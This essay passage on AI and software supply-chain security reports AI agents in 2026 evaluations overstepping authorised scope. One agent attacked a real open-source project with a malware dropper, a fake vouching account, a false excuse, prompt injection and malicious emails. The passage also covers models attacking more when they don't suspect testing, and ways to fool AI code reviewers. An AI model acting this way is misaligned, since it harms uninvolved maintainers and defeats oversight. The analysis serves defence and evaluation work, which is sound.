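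The table shows how much the outcome depends on which machine the attackers reach in an ordinary cluster without special protection for the weights.

| Machine | What root there gives | What the attackers still need |
|---|---|---|
| Login gateway | Connections to the machines behind it | Access to a machine with weights |
| Server with a whole model | All the weights of that model | A way to get them out |
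| One server in an 18-server rack | About an eighteenth of the model, plus any stored files its jobs may read | The other parts, if those files are out of reach |
| Management server | The ability to change or reinstall the other machines | Time to do so without anyone noticing |
| Developer's computer | Code, documents and the developer's current logins | Weights, if developers can't copy them directly |

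Management servers are valuable to attackers because the rest of the cluster trusts them. NVIDIA's bill of materials lists Ubuntu 24.04.1 on the head nodes that manage a GB200 cluster and in the DGX OS on its compute nodes. Using the same system everywhere saves work, but it also means one infected package could put a backdoor on every type of machine.

Several defences can keep someone with root access from reaching the weights. RAND recommends that authorised users work with the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult, and that the code behind this interface contain as little outside software as possible. For its fourth security level, it adds confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts data in memory so that even the host's administrator cannot read it. This could stop a backdoor on the host, but not one inside the protected area, where the data has to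 be readable and the model still needs an operating system or at least some libraries.

RAND also recommends regularly comparing machines with an approved master copy, which would reveal a library altered on a single server. But if the backdoor had come with an official Ubuntu update, the master copy would contain it too, and every machine would pass.

### Getting the weights out

Weights are large, which makes them harder to steal than passwords or documents. RAND cited an estimate that the weights of GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model at the time, took up terabytes. The time needed to copy them is simply

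time = size ÷ rate

and for 2 terabytes this works out as follows.

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 7.6 months |

Without limits on outgoing data, an attacker with a fast connection could finish sending data out before anyone looked at an alert. A strict limit would force the attacker to stay hidden for weeks or months. RAND therefore includes such limits in its fourth level and wants the hardware to enforce them, because software limits do little against someone with root.

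Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought this measure extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Both views are understandable, because so much depends on where the limit applies. If a rack serving customers produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes each, its legitimate output is only 400 kilobytes per second, and sending out 2 terabytes at that rate would take 58 days. A limit for each rack could therefore be quite strict without affecting customers. A single limit for an entire company, with hundreds of racks and researchers who move large files, would have to be far looser. Attackers can also shrink the weights by storing each number less precisely, if they accept a slightly worse model.

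At least one AI company has adopted the idea. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter security that included early controls on how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights. It said the size of the weights gave defenders an advantage. But Anthropic designed the standard mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups, and did not promise that it would keep out the most capable states.

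Complete isolation would be more effective. For its fifth level, RAND wants companies to store all weights, except the copies customers are using, on a network with no outside connection. A backdoor there could not receive commands or send data out, so it could still do damage but could hardly steal anything. The exception is important because companies earn their money from the copies customers use. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach this level, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

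Limits on outgoing data protect an AI company's other secrets much less. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's study to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. These techniques are often short enough to explain in a conversation, and a backdoor wouldn't need to reach the compute servers to steal one. Root access to one developer's computer might reveal a valuable technique in a few pages of text, which would pass unnoticed through any practical limit on outgoing data.

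### Would a state use this route?

Small system libraries look attractive to a state partly because AI companies have little control over them. A company can vet its employees and lock its buildings, but it did not choose liblzma and has probably never spoken to the person who maintains it. The attackers would not need an insider. By the rough estimate given earlier, the whole xz operation may have cost less than a million dollars, and success would have given the attackers access to many organisations. The vendors' published checks would not have found the backdoor. RAND adds that most advanced attackers persist for years before anyone discovers them, and that officials it interviewed said the public never hears of most operations by the best-resourced states. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that states have ignored this route.

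However, an operation like this is slow and hard to aim at a particular target. The people behind Jia Tan worked for more than two years and then depended on distributions adopting the backdoored version before a release deadline. A state that wanted one company's weights could not be sure that the company would install the library, load it in a suitable program and leave that program where the state could reach it. The backdoor would also be closed everywhere once anyone found it, as Freund did on a test machine that the attackers probably didn't know existed.

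RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes many that a state could direct at one company. An attacker could use a stolen password, a flaw that the company has been slow to patch, or an unpublished flaw. RAND expects capable states to have several unpublished flaws in reserve at any time. A state could also bribe or threaten an employee, or have one of its own people apply for a job. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks were, but most agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study of AI techniques rated attacks through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states.

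RAND mentions two models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, that leaked onto the internet. In both cases, someone with legitimate access appears to have leaked the model, without needing a backdoor. These leaks were not state operations, and the models were much less closely guarded than the best ones are now.

A rough calculation with guessed probabilities shows why the answer depends on what the state wants. Suppose a backdoor has a 30% chance of reaching a stable release unnoticed. If it does, at any one AI company there is a 50% chance that the library loads into a suitable program, then a 30% chance that the attackers can connect to it, a 40% chance that they get from there to the weights, and a 30% chance that they copy the weights out before someone stops them. The overall chance of stealing that company's weights is about 0.5%, which is low for two years of work.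 But if ten companies had weights worth stealing, and success at one did not affect the chances at the others, the chance of succeeding at least once would be about 5%.

Planting such a backdoor only for AI would also be strange, because the same library runs in banks, ministries and telephone networks, which a state might want to access even if it didn't care about model weights. RAND points out that once a state has paid to develop a capability, using it against one more target costs very little. On that reasoning, the most plausible threat of this kind to AI companies is a backdoor that someone planted for general espionage and later tried on them as well. Each attempt would still risk exposing the backdoor, so its owners would have good reason to try a stolen password or a bribed employee first.

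## 2026: AI agents as false contributors and as code reviewers

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, then invented a second user to vouch for it. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself, running programs and often using the internet. Nobody had told this one to attack the project. It was taking a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines the most capable models, and had wrongly concluded that it could use the project to finish the test.

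AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) therefore went wrong, compared with one of 35 for Sol. These rates are weak evidence about other settings, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused what it had left behind.

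AISI had allowed open internet access so that the agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. The public cannot use the models without these filters. The instructions listed which networks the agents could attack, but OpenAI notes that they did not say how the agents could use the internet. Some runs also had the wrong instructions, which led the agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits. AISI does not think this fully explains the agents' behaviour, since they behaved the same way in some runs with the right instructions.

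### How a student and a maintainer stopped it

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the developer of the project, myNetwork, had an email address at a domain the agent had also seen in the test network's records. The agent decided that infecting the developer's software would give it control of its target. It submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) containing a dropper, a program that installs malware.

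Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the dropper and warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the code, claimed that the malicious part had been left in by accident from private testing, and kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change. The second account joined in, claiming to be a myNetwork user who had reviewed the code and would find it helpful.

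Demir later told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI, and that the replies had made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with Claude's help, and found that he had been right. The maintainer closed the request.

Demir also found that the agent had used a technique called prompt injection, hiding instructions to the same developer's AI coding assistant in a discussion page of another of the developer's projects. The agent had also sent malicious emails to two developers. None of these attempts succeeded, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

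AISI learned of this on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped every run within an hour. By then the agent had spent 34 hours on the attempted backdoor, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). AISI's monitoring was general and did not track the agents' actions in real time.

AISI asked readers to interpret the incident cautiously, because it had seen few events, under very specific conditions, and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. But it wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert.

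### Did the agent know that the people were real?

The agent's written reasoning was inconsistent, treating the internet as real at some points and the maintainer as a character in the test at others. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), examines whether the belief that the maintainer was a character caused the attack.

A model working on a long task periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious pull request and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation and separately asked it about the maintainer.

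After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project had a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. They admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

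If Mythos 5 behaved in July as it did in these experiments, the myNetwork developer could not have relied on stopping it by explaining that they were a real person.

### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated projects

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether it would behave similarly. This time other AI models simulated everything outside the agent, including the open-source projects and their maintainers. The cyber classifiers were again turned off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

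Astra wrote malicious contributions and created fake identities to deceive developers. In some runs it first made honest contributions to build trust, which is closer to Jia Tan's method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's early results, in which this kind of behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it appeared in 2 of 500.

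AISI then made the simulation more realistic, partly because Astra had kept spotting mistakes in it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that Astra attempted complete supply-chain attacks in the new version more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. In ten scenarios where Astra had behaved worst, AISI found that adding one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", reduced the most severe attacks from 26 of 50 samples to 4 of 49.

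In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

In November, Järviniemi and colleagues published results for eight models on 100 simulated scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Samples in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
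|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The low figures are less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. The newer Anthropic models usually gave better reasons, but they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing whether they would behave as their developers intended. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising the test.

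Astra's high figure is uncertain for the opposite reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. If it would attack only simulated people, the figure overstates the risk to real maintainers. But its judgement of what was real was unreliable. It once concluded that a file was probably fake because it had miscounted the 64 characters in the file's fingerprint as 63.

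In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra misbehaved less than Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on the blog of the security company Socket, Gooding quotes OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of 54,218 ordinary programming tasks. Astra may well be safer than Sol for everyday work but more dangerous when a task seems impossible and the model has internet access. A maintainer who receives a pull request cannot tell which situation produced it.

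### How close this came to xz

| | xz, 2021 to 2024 | myNetwork, July 2026 | Astra in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 28 months from first patch to backdoored release | 34 hours | At most 200 turns per run |
| History in the project | Hundreds of useful commits | None; the accounts were new | A few honest contributions in some runs |
| Support from other personas | Pressure on the maintainer, probably from sock puppets | One account that vouched for the code | Fake identities in some runs |
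| Authority gained | Co-maintainer who published releases | None | None over any real project |
| Outcome | Two backdoored releases; an outsider found them by chance | A student and the maintainer rejected the code | No real target |

Jia Tan's campaign lasted about 600 times as long as the agent's and was much better concealed. Jia Tan prepared excuses in advance, but the agent offered one only after Demir had found the malware, and it rewrote the history of its changes while people were already looking at them. The agent also put the malicious code in the pull request, where a careful reader could see it, while Jia Tan's trigger never entered the repository.

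The social side was more convincing. Two accounts were enough to make Demir doubt a correct finding, much as Kumar and Ens had made it seem that xz's users wanted a new maintainer. Demir could check the finding by running the code, but Collin had no equivalent test in 2022 because the patches were good and only the intent behind them was wrong.

The simulated honest contributions are harder to compare. They suggest Astra can come up with Jia Tan's basic strategy without anyone proposing it. But building trust over part of a 200-turn run is much easier than building it over two years. The maintainers in the simulation were also AI models, which may be easier to win over than a person who has looked after the same code since 2009.

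### What a persona might cost now

The xz operation needed someone to pose as Jia Tan for years, and an agent could do much of that work more cheaply. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a rough idea of the price. In another AISI test, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in 5 hours 18 minutes, using an estimated $50 of computing, or about $9.40 an hour. The table applies that hourly rate to the earlier estimate that Jia Tan's public work took 10 to 25 hours a week for 126 weeks.

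| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 1,260 | 3,150 |
| Cost with a person, at $200,000 a year | $140,000 | $350,000 |
| Cost with an agent, at $9.40 an hour | $12,000 | $30,000 |

The agent costs about a twelfth as much as a person, and the difference could be larger because a model writes a patch or a polite email much faster. Someone would still have to choose the targets and check the work, which would reduce the difference.

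A lower price matters mainly because it allows many attempts at once. Fifty personas at the low estimate would cost about $600,000, which is within the range estimated earlier for the whole xz operation. Suppose that each had only a 2% chance of becoming a maintainer. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Fifty personas run by the same model would probably not be independent. They might write in similar ways and make the same mistakes, so someone who exposed one could search for the rest. Even the three personas in the xz case, Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan, shared spelling mistakes and a style of email address. The attackers would also need fifty suitable projects, each with a maintainer who wanted help.

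None of the tests shows that an agent can do this. No agent in them kept up an identity for months or won a maintainer's rights. To do so, an agent would have to remember private conversations, defend its design choices and stay consistent through years of disagreements. The July agents did manage one small part of the job, since later runs picked up work that earlier ones had left. But their behaviour got one account suspended and attracted a student's attention within days. An attacker would have to instruct an agent to be patient, whereas AISI tested agents that had not been asked to attack anyone.

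The companies that run the models might notice such a campaign. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools, but Gooding notes that this monitoring can lag behind the model's actions and does not cover every interface equally. A false persona making honest contributions would also be hard to distinguish from any other programmer using AI. A state could avoid the monitoring by running a freely available model on its own computers.

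### AI models as reviewers

The same abilities can help defenders. OpenAI's Aardvark, an agent that looks for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, found new flaws in open-source software during private testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. OpenAI said it would offer Aardvark free to some non-commercial projects. When it released Astra, it also committed $1 billion to Daybreak, a programme that subsidises access to its security tools.

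Daybreak is meant to cover open-source maintainers with few resources for security, such as Collin. But OpenAI planned to start with organisations in the United States, and Collin lives in Finland. It also planned to spend the money over six months, and a project like his is at risk of attack for much longer than that.

Finding accidental flaws also differs from finding a backdoor. A tool that searched xz's readable code for memory errors could have found every one and still missed the malicious code hidden in the test files.

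Models have become very good at working out what compiled programs do. In OpenAI's reverse-engineering test, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts. That is encouraging, because the xz backdoor was 88 kilobytes of machine code with no readable text. But the score doesn't show how often the model would flag a harmless package as malicious, which the maintainers of a Linux distribution would also need to know.

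Backdoors are so rare that this false-alarm rate largely decides whether the reviews are useful. If *p* is the share of releases that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious releases that the model flags, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, the chance that a flagged release is really malicious is

*dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a distribution takes in 30,000 new versions a year, one of them contains a backdoor, and the model has a 90% chance of flagging it. Suppose also that a person needs two hours to investigate each alarm. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of any model. They give the following results.

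| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Hours spent on them | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 60 | 3% |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the distribution would need more than three people working full time on false alarms, which is more than a volunteer project could spare. At 1%, one person could do the work in four months, a reasonable amount of time for a good chance of catching the next backdoor like the one in xz. But after dismissing 299 false alarms, that person might dismiss the real one too. In March 2024, Fedora's testers got a real warning from a tool they trusted and took it for an ordinary bug.

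An attacker can also try to manipulate the AI reviewer. The July agent's hidden instructions were meant for an AI assistant that would read the project's discussions, and a malicious contributor could put similar instructions in a source file or a comment. In tests by the security company Gray Swan that Gooding cites, attacks of this kind succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% for Sol. The attackers in those tests tried to make the model steal data or cause damage. Getting it to overlook a few lines of a build script might be easier or harder, but a reviewer that fails even occasionally should not be the only one.

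### More contributions for the same maintainers

AI tools also give maintainers more to review. Maintainers were already complaining about poor AI-written contributions, and a convincing contribution takes time to review whether or not it is malicious. Demir had to read the change, argue with two accounts, test the code and check his conclusion with another AI. The agent could have started again the next day under a new name, and AISI found that it had considered doing so.

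Gooding points out that whoever runs an agent benefits from its initiative, while an unrelated maintainer has to detect when that initiative has become an attack. The maintainer sees only the contribution, not the agent's instructions or reasoning. In AISI's tests, the reasoning was often the clearest evidence that something was wrong.

Heavier workloads could make Jia Tan's method more effective. A maintainer with a hundred mediocre pull requests to sort through has more reason to welcome an offer of help, and an agent could both send the bad pull requests and pose as the helper. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but it would only be a more automated version of what Kumar and Ens did to Collin. AI reviewers might be most useful here, by taking over routine checks so that maintainers have less need of help from strangers.

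### Would a model have flagged the xz tarball?

Whether an AI reviewer would have caught the backdoor depends mostly on what it had to review. If it had been given only the commit that added the two test files, it could have done little more than flag that the program used to generate them was missing. It would have had to flag many legitimate commits for the same reason, and Jia Tan would probably have had an explanation ready.

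The model would have had a much better chance with both the release tarball and the repository. A simple comparison program would have listed build-to-host.m4 among the files found only in the tarball, along with many harmless generated ones. A person would find it tedious to check them all, but a model could compare each with the GNU project's published copy and would soon have found the added lines. It could then have run those lines in isolation and seen them extract a hidden script from a supposedly corrupt archive. Current models can do work comparable to Coldwind's analysis of the scripts, and I would expect a good one to flag this tarball, provided someone had told it to make the comparison.

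A model could also have reviewed the compiled library, but if it had compiled the tarball itself, outside a Debian or Red Hat package build, the library would have been clean. In Debian's own package, it could have noticed a large amount of machine code that matched nothing in the source.

Nobody can now test this fairly on xz, because models' training data includes many published analyses of the attack and they may recognise the file names. Gooding reports that OpenAI gave a similar warning about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on known vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built an internal benchmark from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. A fair test would need new backdoors hidden in other packages, mixed with many clean releases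 so that testers could count false alarms.

Even if a model passed such a test, attackers could use it too. Jia Tan could not know in advance that Freund would notice a half-second delay. A future attacker could submit a draft backdoor to the same public model that a distribution uses, see what it flags, and revise the code until it flags nothing. Distributions could make this harder by using several models and keeping some of their checks private, though open-source projects usually prefer to work in public.
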